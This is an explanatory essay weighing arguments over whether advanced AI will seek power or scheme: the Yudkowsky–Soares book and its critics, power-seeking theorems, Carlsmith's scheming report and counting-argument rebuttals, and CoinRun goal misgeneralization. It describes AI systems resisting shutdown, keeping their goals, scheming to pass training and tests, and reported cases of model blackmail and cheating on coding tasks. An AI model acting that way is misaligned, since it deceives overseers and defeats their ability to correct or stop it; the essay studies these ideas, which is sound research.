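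Goertzel's own plan depended on being able to repair early AI systems. He wanted researchers to build systems such as "artificial toddlers", video game characters and robot helpers, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity could then use better theories to decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or do something else. He doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe in advance, because any proof would rest on current physics, which scientists may revise, and on a mathematical definition of friendliness, which nobody has. He worried most that malicious people would misuse the early systems, a danger that remains even if the systems do what their users want.

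### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they hold that the major AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that life on Earth will end if the companies succeed.

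The book's argument is about the selection process that produces current AI systems, which is training by gradient descent. A computer measures how far a neural network's output is from what the trainers want, slightly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the gap, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that what a company thinks it is asking for has no simple, predictable relationship to what it trains the AI to do, the motives the AI develops, or how the AI will act on those motives when it has more power. They compare training to evolution, where nobody watching early humans could easily have predicted that their descendants would love ice cream.

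Yudkowsky and Soares go on to say that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". This is a much stronger claim than that its preferences are unpredictable. Unpredictability supports a pessimistic forecast no better than it supported Cowen's optimistic one. They support the stronger claim partly by counting goals. Many goals could lead an AI to act nicely in training, they say, and most of those would have terrible results if the AI pursued them hard. AIs with these goals would pass every test, and the chance of getting one depends on how strongly training favors such goals as well as on how many there are.

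In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel repeated his old objection that choosing a truly random mind would be "a very bizarre and difficult thing to do". He argued that real AIs will come from a very biased distribution, starting with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. One of his readers pointed out that the book's warning covers AI built with anything like current technology, while Goertzel is building his own system, Hyperon, very differently. His objection is less effective against the book than it was against Salamon, because the book is about training, not random minds. An AI whose purpose is to serve some humans could also be very bad for the others.

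Goertzel also argues that intelligence and values tend to go together in practice. His example is that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and also show more warmth and compassion. But mammals feed and protect their young for long periods, so evolution would have favored caring in them whatever their intelligence. The example therefore supports predicting a mind's values from how it originated at least as well as it supports a link between intelligence and kindness.

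Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, dispute the claim about training. They founded the AI company Mechanize and note that its critics say its work will end in the world's destruction, so they have a stake in the answer. They object to the method of counting goals, using the example of a colleague who brings homemade biscuits to the office. The colleague might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. Most of the possible motives may not be generous, but nobody refuses a biscuit for that reason without specific evidence against the colleague.

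The example shows that counting motives doesn't tell us how probable they are. But people trust the colleague because they know a great deal about how humans come to be the way they are and how rarely humans poison one another. The two sides disagree about whether anyone has comparable knowledge of a trained AI.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which hold very little of the information in its brain and nothing it learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly, so they expect a much closer match between training and behaviour, and conclude that "you do get what you train for". They think gradient descent is more like human learning. A child raised in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably come to think so too.

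The difference between genes and networks weakens the comparison with ice cream, but finer control doesn't help when two networks give the same outputs on all the training data. The measured gap is then the same for both, so the data alone don't steer gradient descent toward the one with better motives. The child who learns to disapprove of moneylenders also starts with a human brain, which has the biases that Sotala thought an AI would lack. A parrot raised in the same house might learn to repeat the words without disapproving of anything.

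Both sides also say that existing systems support their view. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour in an online appendix, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and Grok making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". They say one would expect such cases if training gives AIs alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are thoroughly human, and that most conversations with chatbots contain none of them. They add that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that training never covered and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone.

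Their argument about the word "alien" is the stronger one. But blackmail is just as harmful when it is humanlike, and as one commenter on their essay noted, a single human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster for everyone else. Good behaviour in everyday use is harder to weigh as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares discount it because companies trained the models repeatedly until they sounded friendly. A friendly manner is indeed weak evidence when training would produce it whatever the motives behind it. By the same reasoning, though, almost nothing a friendly AI did could count in its favour, which is why Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer them by naming a test on which a system with good motives would behave differently from one with bad motives before either became dangerous.

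The two sides also disagree, as Goertzel and the institute did, about whether people can fix problems with AI as they appear. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone and the time after. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between the two periods. They expect AIs to pass through a middle stage similar to Microsoft's position today, too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. People could find and correct problems during that stage, as they did with cars and planes. They point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

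A long middle stage would help with any fault that appears in weak systems before it becomes dangerous in strong ones. Cheating on coding tasks is one such fault, and engineers found it while the stakes were low. But a gradual rise in power wouldn't expose an AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to be sure of winning. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to dragons that all turn on their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows how they would behave.

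## Agents given goals at random

Yudkowsky and Soares count the goals that would pass training but don't say how probable each one is. Several mathematicians and philosophers have stated a distribution over goals, or a rule for counting them, and worked out what agents with those goals would do.

Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's name for his point that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Among these means he lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He treats two claims as one: that these means would help with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them.

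In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts much of the first claim but denies that the second follows. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he might fail. Some people have told him that a superintelligence could get wealth and technology with few drawbacks. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so they are already assuming something about what the superintelligence wants.

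### One end state or three

Suppose an agent in a maze has to turn left or right. The left turn leads to an end state, A, where the agent stays forever. The right turn leads to a junction, from which the agent can go to B, C or D and stay there. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and it always goes where the reward is highest.

If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each end state is equally likely to be the best. The agent therefore turns right with probability 3/4.

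An agent that seeks the highest reward can turn left to reach end state A, or right to reach any one of three others. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 7, 4 and 1 to the four end states. A gets the 10 in six of them, and the agent turns right in the other 18. If A is shutdown, the agent avoids it in those 18 cases, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. When the rewards are assigned at random, the probability of turning right is therefore 75 per cent. With 99 end states on the right instead of three, it rises to 99 per cent.

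### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this result for Markov decision processes. These models have a finite number of states, each with a reward, and the agent's action, sometimes together with chance, determines the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward on average.

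The proof works by swapping rewards. Whenever an assignment of rewards in the maze makes the agent turn left, A has the highest reward, so swapping A's reward with B's makes the agent turn right. Different left-turn assignments become different right-turn assignments, so at least as many assignments favour the right as the left. The swap works because the right side of the maze contains a copy of the left side, with B in place of A. In a larger environment, the theorem requires the futures available after one action to contain a relabelled copy of the futures available after the other.

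Turner and colleagues conclude that "most" reward functions favour the action that leaves more options open. They mean that, for any initial assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour this action as favour the alternative. The count gives every rearrangement equal weight, though they acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

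They define the power of a state as the average reward an optimal agent could collect starting from it, over a range of reward functions. If rewards in the maze are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the agent cares only about where it ends up, A has a power of 1/2. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards.

However, an agent doesn't always do best by moving to the state with more power. Suppose a main station has trains to three towns, and a local station has faster trains to two of them. The main station gives a traveller more options, but if she is equally likely to want any of the three towns, the local station is better for her two times out of three. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has an example with the same odds, in which the action that leads to more power is optimal with probability 1/3.

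Researchers often model shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues prove that agents who maximise their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any particular state of this kind if they could settle in others. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, though most are unrelated to the game's usual score. The same theorem also covers harmless behaviour, such as a robot's tendency not to stand forever on one particular spot in the middle of a room. The paper doesn't prove the conjecture that such agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense.

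### Training that rewards the single end state

Now suppose engineers want the agent to go to A, so they set the reward at 1 there and 0 everywhere else. An optimal agent then always turns left. Turning right is still optimal under three of the four ways to assign a single 1 and three 0s, but the probability that the agent turns right has fallen from 75 per cent to zero.

Training could also fail. In the last column below, training has a 90 per cent chance of making A the best end state, and if it fails, the agent's rewards are a random draw.

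| End states on the right | Chance of turning right with random rewards | Chance of turning right after training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 7.5% |
| 99 | 99% | 9.9% |
| 999,999 | 99.9999% | just under 10% |

Adding more end states cannot raise the last column above 10 per cent, which is the chance that training fails. A 10 per cent chance could still be far too high if A is the shutdown of a dangerous machine.

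Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who knows that all the reward lies on one side also knows which way the agent will go. They say that without prior information we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking, but that we do have prior information, because AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They think designers may still find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but the theorem has no bearing on this claim, which is about the designers' skill.

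### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow suspects that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task than to have any other possible desire. For the sake of argument, though, he assumes that a superintelligent agent, which he names Sia, gets its desires at random, and he asks what Sia would probably do.

A "world" in Gallow's model is a complete way things could turn out, including what Sia does. Sia's desires give each world a number, which is higher the more Sia likes that world. Gallow draws these numbers under three conditions. Every world has the same expected number, numbers above that average are as likely as numbers equally far below it, and knowing how much Sia likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes the others. For some results he also assumes that each world's number follows a bell curve with the same spread. He doesn't assign probabilities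 to the decisions Sia might face, because he knows of no natural way to do so.

Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. But when Sia has three or more options, or faces a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each lead to one world for certain, while a third is equally likely to lead to any of four worlds. The value of the third act is an average of four draws. An average is less likely than a single draw to be very high or very low, so the uncertain act is less often the best. Sia chooses it about 28 per cent of the time and each of the others about 36 per cent. In Gallow's illustration the three probabilities are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also proves that each act in a choice among three has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, so none can have more than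 a 50 per cent chance.

Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. Sia changes its desires only if it prefers "change and get *a*" to both "keep and get *a*" and "keep and get *b*". If the values it assigns to these three outcomes come from the same distribution, Sia has a two-in-three chance of keeping its desires.

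Finally, Sia favours acts that lead to more choices later, and this bias can be very strong, depending on the decision. Suppose a different prize is available each day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. Sia takes the first day's prize only if it likes it better than all the others. With four prizes it waits with probability 3/4, as in the maze, and with 100 prizes it waits 99 per cent of the time.

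### Why Gallow thinks the biases fall short

Bostrom concluded that an existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. Gallow thinks his own results give this at most weak support, because the biases he found don't match the items on Bostrom's list very well.

Making itself more intelligent, for example, may leave more to chance, since Sia can't know in advance what a more intelligent version of itself would choose. A world without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they fought back. Such a world might also offer Sia fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on it. The bias towards keeping its desires is closer to what Bostrom had in mind, and Gallow accepts that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change those desires. But people could also help Sia get what it wants.

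A bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival either. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If Sia survives a round, it gets the same choice again. All else being equal, Sia is more likely to play, because playing opens up many more possible plans. The example works only because the safe option ends the game. Outside such games, staying alive usually keeps more choices open than dying does.

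Gallow also distinguishes "more likely than the alternatives" from "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still unlikely to pick either. In the same way, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be very unlikely to do it. The distinction matters when Sia has many options, but less so when there are only a few and one of them preserves most of the possible futures, as in the game with 100 prizes.

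### Would Sia improve its technology?

A reader of Gallow's draft objected that none of his models contain actions like those on Bostrom's list, such as improving technology, which is useful because it makes later actions more effective. Gallow proved that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans, but the reader wanted to know how often the best of all the plans begins by improving technology. Even if Gallow's theorem is true, the best plan could begin that way for almost every set of goals Sia might have.

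Gallow replied that he wanted to prove things about every decision, not about one model. He saw two opposing biases in the reader's case. Sia is more likely to gain power because doing so opens up more plans, but less likely to because those plans leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias was stronger. The reader then proposed a case with neither bias, in which nothing happens by chance and better technology makes each action bigger without adding more actions.

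A small example shows what they disagree about. Suppose Sia has three moves to set a dial that starts at 0. Each move turns the dial down one notch, leaves it alone or turns it up one notch. Sia can instead use its first move to fit a bigger gear, so that each later turn moves the dial ten notches. There are four possible first moves and nine ways to continue after each, which gives 36 complete histories.

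If how much Sia likes each history is drawn independently from the same distribution, each history is equally likely to be its favourite. Nine of the 36 histories begin with Sia fitting the gear, so Sia fits the gear first with probability 1/4, the same as for any other first move.

Now suppose Sia cares only about how close the dial ends up to a target, and the target is equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 100. Without the gear, Sia can reach every notch from −3 to 3. With the gear, it can reach −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, which brings it closer to any target more than 6.5 notches from 0. Sia therefore fits the gear 93.5 per cent of the time.

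Both figures come from goals picked at random. They differ because in the first calculation, how much Sia likes one history is independent of how much it likes any other, while in the second, Sia values similar results similarly. Other readers of the draft criticised Gallow for assuming independence. He answered that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked which distribution his critics would use to show that Sia would probably seek power.

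Most of the goals people might give an AI, such as curing a disease or making money, concern results, and an agent that cares about results usually values similar results about equally. For such agents, Bostrom's claim about technology is probably stronger than Gallow's theorems suggest.

### From wanting power to taking over

An agent that wants a bigger gear doesn't necessarily want to take over the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), therefore adds a stronger claim to the two that Gallow separated. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the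 law.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably have somewhat undesirable goals. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. A catastrophe would require a much larger fault, such as giving far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. He doubts that advanced systems will have such faults, partly because language models understand moral reasons. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds. The refusal is weak evidence for his view, since an AI can know what is right without caring about it.

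One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is that resisting shutdown is different from seeking to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that already wanted to disempower them, but not why it wanted to. Power in Turner's sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and it would be equally useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales.

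Another objection concerns how researchers count states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If nine such states replaced A in the maze, nine of the twelve end states would lie on the left, and an agent with random rewards would turn left 75 per cent of the time. If the theorem is a good guide to what AI systems will do, engineers could remove the danger by building Dreamland.

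Thorstad is more sympathetic to the reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them similarly. But then nobody can predict an agent's behaviour by counting states, in Dreamland or in the original maze. The probability depends on how someone chose to divide up the possibilities, as with Bertrand's chords. A defender of the theorem could plausibly say that the futures open to a running AI differ in ways that matter more than the number of sheep. The argument would then depend on what AI systems are likely to care about, and counting states would add little.

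Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit a crime.

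This is the most damaging of the three objections, because it applies to any argument that turns a count of rearrangements into a probability. But Thorstad also claims that a superintelligence would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its moral learning and training data were far from perfect. His confidence about himself rests on knowledge of humans, and he gives no comparable account of how an AI would acquire decent values.

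### Do the results apply to trained agents?

The original theorems apply only to agents that act optimally, and Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman trained agents rarely act optimally in complicated environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A procedure whose decisions depend on adjustable settings, such as a training method that takes a reward function, is "retargetable" if rearranging the settings can switch its decision from one outcome to another.

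Suppose we can match every setting that leads to A with *n* different settings that lead elsewhere, without using any of them twice. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead elsewhere as lead to A. In the maze *n* is 3, because we can swap A's reward with B's, C's or D's, and 18 of the 24 assignments lead elsewhere while 6 lead to A. The agent doesn't have to be intelligent. One of the paper's examples is a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, so five of the six settings lead to survival. A rule that always chooses death isn't retargetable, because changing the number doesn't change its choice.

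Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards for items makes it leave. A better algorithm could also explore the next three rooms, one of which contains a sword. If the better algorithm trains an agent that stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes the agent leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better training methods to be more retargetable and to produce agents that seek power under most settings.

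But retargetability also makes it easier to aim an agent at something harmless. The paper notes that if an agent is rewarded only for being in the starting state, any reasonable training method will produce one that stays there. The more closely an agent's behaviour follows its settings, the more it depends on the engineers' choice of settings, which is not random.

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an agent may not end up wanting what its engineers reward. If it doesn't, the engineers' choice of reward determines less about its goals than it seems to. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would give an agent different internal goals, but their theorem doesn't show which goal a given reward would produce.

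In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár built on the same model to argue that power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents. Such an argument has to account for what the agent has already learned. Suppose training has taught the agent in the maze to prefer A to B and C, but the agent has never visited D. If its liking for D is a new draw from the same distribution, A is still its favourite with probability 3/4, so the chance that it turns right falls from 75 to 25 per cent.

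If the agent instead finds 97 unfamiliar end states on the right, there are 100 end states in all, and the chance that A is still its favourite is only 3 per cent. Good behaviour in training would then be a poor guide to what the agent does next. But this figure assumes that what the agent learned about A, B and C has no effect on how much it likes the unfamiliar states, and learning systems generalise from what they have seen. An agent that had learned to prefer obeying instructions, and was instructed to go to A, could still turn left however many new end states it found, while a single new end state could be enough to make an agent that had learned to prefer novelty turn right.

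## The counting argument that AIs will scheme

An AI can learn the wrong preference in training without trying to deceive anyone. Some researchers also worry about an AI that knows people are training it and behaves well on purpose so that it can do what it wants later.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a schemer as an AI that understands how people are training it and tries to score well in training specifically to gain power later for itself or for other AIs. An AI that flatters users because careless trainers reward flattery isn't a schemer, and neither is one that only wants the reward. A schemer is harder to detect than these because it would also try to pass any test designed to reveal its motives.

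Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the foundation Open Philanthropy, put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent. His estimate is for an AI that is somewhat more capable than humans, has coherent goals, understands its situation, and was trained with the standard methods of 2023 on long and varied real-world tasks. A substantial part of the estimate comes from a counting argument.

### Carlsmith's premises

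Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during each training session. The argument then has four steps:

1. To score well without scheming, the AI needs a fairly specific goal. It could want gold coins, or something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants as many paperclips, as many staples or as much happiness as possible, it has the same reason to collect coins now.
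3. So of all the possible AIs that would score well, more are schemers than not.
4. Other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that scoring well is a good way for an AI to gain power for its goal. This may be false, because training might keep changing the AI's goal no matter how well it behaves, or because its chance of ever gaining power might be too small to justify the effort.

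The counting argument is better than the one about random minds that Goertzel attributed to Salamon, because it counts only AIs that would do well in training. Carlsmith points out that most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, yet factories routinely build cars. His own count allows for selection for high reward, but it may leave out other ways training favours some AIs over others.

For this reason he doesn't accept the step from "more" to "probably" as it stands, and he calls the version that relies on it the strict counting argument. That version depends on every AI that scores well being equally likely, but training might favour one whole kind of AI. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Suppose Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and no others. If every restaurant is equally likely, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 91 per cent. If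 both cuisines are equally likely, it is 50 per cent. If Bob much prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters.

Training could easily overcome even an enormous count. Carlsmith imagines, using a ratio he admits he made up, that 2^100 goals lead to scheming for every one that doesn't, or about 10^30 to one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining goals, a hundred steps are enough to cancel that ratio, and a large training run may take more than a million. But this works only if the steps remove scheming goals faster than other goals. If every step removed half of each group, the ratio would still be 2^100 to one at the end.

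Carlsmith thinks training may well work against schemers, because scheming takes extra thought. Suppose a network can carry out 10,000 calculations in sequence before it responds, and a schemer needs ten of them to work out that it should behave well. It then has 0.1 per cent less computing left for the task. A schemer might need fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) because its goal is simpler, but he estimates that this saves at most a millionth of them. He concludes that the extra thought probably hurts a schemer more than the simpler goal helps it, although both effects may be too small to change what training produces.

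Carlsmith does give weight to a looser argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still score well, so without a good reason to think that training will avoid them all, people should take the possibility seriously. The number of goals that would lead an AI to behave well still matters in this version. An AI might also behave well because it wants its developers to get a pay rise, but Carlsmith gives that very little weight because it requires one peculiar goal. He concedes that the looser argument is informal and unprincipled, and wonders whether it persuades him partly because the people around him already take scheming seriously.

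### The parallel with memorised data

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. They object that the same form of argument leads to a conclusion everyone knows is false.

Their argument is about overfitting, in which a network fits its training data but fails on new cases. A network has to follow a fairly specific rule to succeed on new cases, while one that overfits can do almost anything on them. So there are more ways to overfit than to learn the rule, and by this argument training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

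In one experiment Belrose and Pope cite, researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs, counting those with leading zeros, and 19,999 possible sums. The network saw only 992 problems. If we picked at random from all the ways of answering that get those 992 right, we would expect about 5,000 correct answers to the other 100 million or so problems, because each answer would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right. The share of these ways of answering that get even half of the new problems right is too small for Belrose and Pope's software to calculate. Yet the trained network learned to solve new problems. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that overfit, so overfitting was possible.

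Belrose and Pope conclude that both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference. They point out that if we applied the principle to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to balance on their corners. They also mention Bertrand's paradox about random chords. They think the looser argument fails as well, because the same reasoning would give substantial weight to overfitting, since there are lots of ways to overfit.

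This defeats the strict version of the counting argument. If counting possibilities gives the wrong answer about addition by so much, nobody should trust it about motives without some further reason. But the parallel is weaker as evidence that AIs won't scheme. Engineers notice overfitting when they test a network on new examples, but a schemer would answer those correctly too, because it wants to look good. A network's success on new examples therefore rules out overfitting but is little evidence against scheming, unless whatever prevents overfitting also prevents scheming.

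Belrose and Pope suggest such a link. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This would make scheming harder to learn, but not necessarily much harder, because a useful chatbot also has to change its answer completely when someone adds the word "not" to a question.

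### Huemer's rule and inner goals

Some philosophers keep the principle of indifference but restrict where it applies. Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope quote, says that if one quantity explains another, we should spread probability evenly over the first and use that to work out the probabilities for the second.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side shorter than 1 centimetre. Spreading probability evenly over the length of the side gives 1/2. Spreading it evenly over the volume, which can be up to 8 cubic centimetres, gives 1/8. If the factory's machine has a dial that sets the length, the length explains the volume, so Huemer's rule gives 1/2.

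Huemer's rule could rescue the counting argument for scheming without rescuing the one for overfitting. If a goal stored inside an AI explains its behaviour, we could treat goals as equally likely without treating behaviours that way. Belrose and Pope don't accept the rule, but they think many people who worry about scheming rely on something like it. So they also argue that goals don't explain behaviour in this way. In their view, an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people use the word "goal" to summarise the resulting behaviour.

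One of their reasons is that a general planning system with a replaceable goal would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal but might be useful for another. Training a whole network for its task usually works better.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit internal goal wouldn't necessarily lead to scheming. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation, uses a second program to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They think a powerful version of this system would work badly but wouldn't plot against anyone. It would find plans that exploit the second program's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, as one might expect.

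The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog is snapping at flies or at little black dots, because in a pond the two are nearly always the same. Belrose and Pope answer that nothing in the frog has to determine which one it is targeting. Evolution only selects for frogs that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only selects for AIs that do the same.

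The answer works for a frog in a pond, but which description fits matters a great deal if someone moves the frog to a laboratory and projects black dots on a wall. A reader made a similar point about people. Evolution produced humans who had plenty of children in past conditions, but South Korea's fertility rate has fallen to 0.78 children per woman. AI companies also expect their systems to work in situations that training didn't include.

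Carlsmith replied that goals do sometimes explain behaviour. If he buys a ticket to New York, it is because he wants to go there and has worked out that the ticket will get him there. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger idea if AIs' goals were only habits. His 25 per cent estimate already assumes an AI with coherent goals, so doubts about inner goals count mainly against that assumption.

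### Was overfitting a reasonable guess?

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but defended the looser argument. He thought it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had seen the evidence. He returned to the example of Bob, whose city now has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Someone who knew nothing about Bob might have guessed that he spent his free afternoon at the cinema, when in fact he played golf. Carlsmith didn't think this wrong guess was much of a reason to stop expecting Bob to eat at a Chinese restaurant.

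The example shows that one wrong guess needn't discredit the method behind it. But the evidence against overfitting comes from many kinds of network and task, so it is more like learning that Bob has ignored the most common choice in every city he has visited. Counting restaurants would then be a poor way to predict his choice, though we still wouldn't know where he ate.

Carlsmith also challenged his critics to say what they would replace indifference with. Suppose we know only that one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer. Nobody designed the town to work like a die, but it seems sensible to think that any particular resident is probably innocent. A critic can agree, because we know that a murder usually has one culprit and that each resident is one person. It is much less clear what would count as one possible AI.

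Another reader added that early networks often did overfit, and engineers had to develop better methods to prevent it. On this view, today's networks succeed because people solved that problem, and nobody has yet done the same work on scheming. More worryingly, engineers could see overfitting and learn from it, but they wouldn't notice a successful schemer.

Some readers also complained that Belrose and Pope began by quoting the strict version as if it were Carlsmith's own, although he had described it without endorsing it. The complaint is fair, even though Belrose and Pope discuss the looser version later. They replied that the two versions hardly differ, because both spread probability roughly evenly over the possible results of training. They thought the strict version was at least precise about what to count.

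### Counting functions, programs and parameters

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who had himself made counting arguments for scheming, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, meaning every possible way of assigning answers to questions. He said they should have counted the programs or networks that produce the answers, and that many different programs can compute the same function.

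Suppose some data points lie on a straight line, and we consider all programs exactly 1,000 bits long. A program that draws the line needs only 100 bits, and the other 900 can be anything, such as comments that the computer ignores, so there are 2^900 such programs. A program that memorises each point needs 500 bits for its table, which leaves 500 bits for whatever it does elsewhere, so there are at most 2^500 of those. The functions that memorise the points far outnumber the line, which is a single function, but the programs that draw the line outnumber the programs that memorise by a factor of at least 2^400.

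So a counting argument can correctly predict that networks will learn general rules. Whether it also predicts scheming depends on how long the relevant programs are. One reader pointed out that "the goal is", followed by whatever comes next in memory, is a shorter instruction than "the goal is helpfulness". An AI with the shorter instruction might end up with an arbitrary goal. To scheme, it would also need the ability to plan and deceive, which takes a long program. The reader answered that a powerful AI would have that ability anyway.

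Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, made the next objection in a memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). He agreed that counting settings of a network's parameters makes more sense than counting functions, but said that nobody understands large networks well enough to estimate what share of those settings leads to scheming. He also saw little reason to think that a count of programs for an idealised computer applies to neural networks. He described two of his own papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

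Turner concluded that the counting argument provides practically no evidence that AIs will scheme. He added that this doesn't make scheming impossible and only removes a common reason for expecting it. He limited his claim to training in which developers build a larger network, train it to predict text and then adjust it lightly using human feedback. He still worried about people deliberately turning AIs into agents and giving them large projects, and about misuse by governments.

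A reply to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* said that this limit left out the case that worries many people. Developers might take an AI that can reason at length and train it for a very long time on tasks where only the final outcome earns a reward. It might then learn to pursue outcomes in general. This gap seriously weakens the memo as reassurance, but it doesn't weaken the memo's criticism of counting, because the risk the reply describes comes from what the training rewards and doesn't depend on how many goals there are.

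### The agent that ran past the coin

An experiment with a simple video game shows what can happen when several goals fit the same training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so an agent would earn the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to go right.

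The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its abilities but was using them for the wrong goal. Further tests suggested that it had learned to move right, rather than to look for the wall that had always been next to the coin.

Other researchers got similar results. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, while a program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

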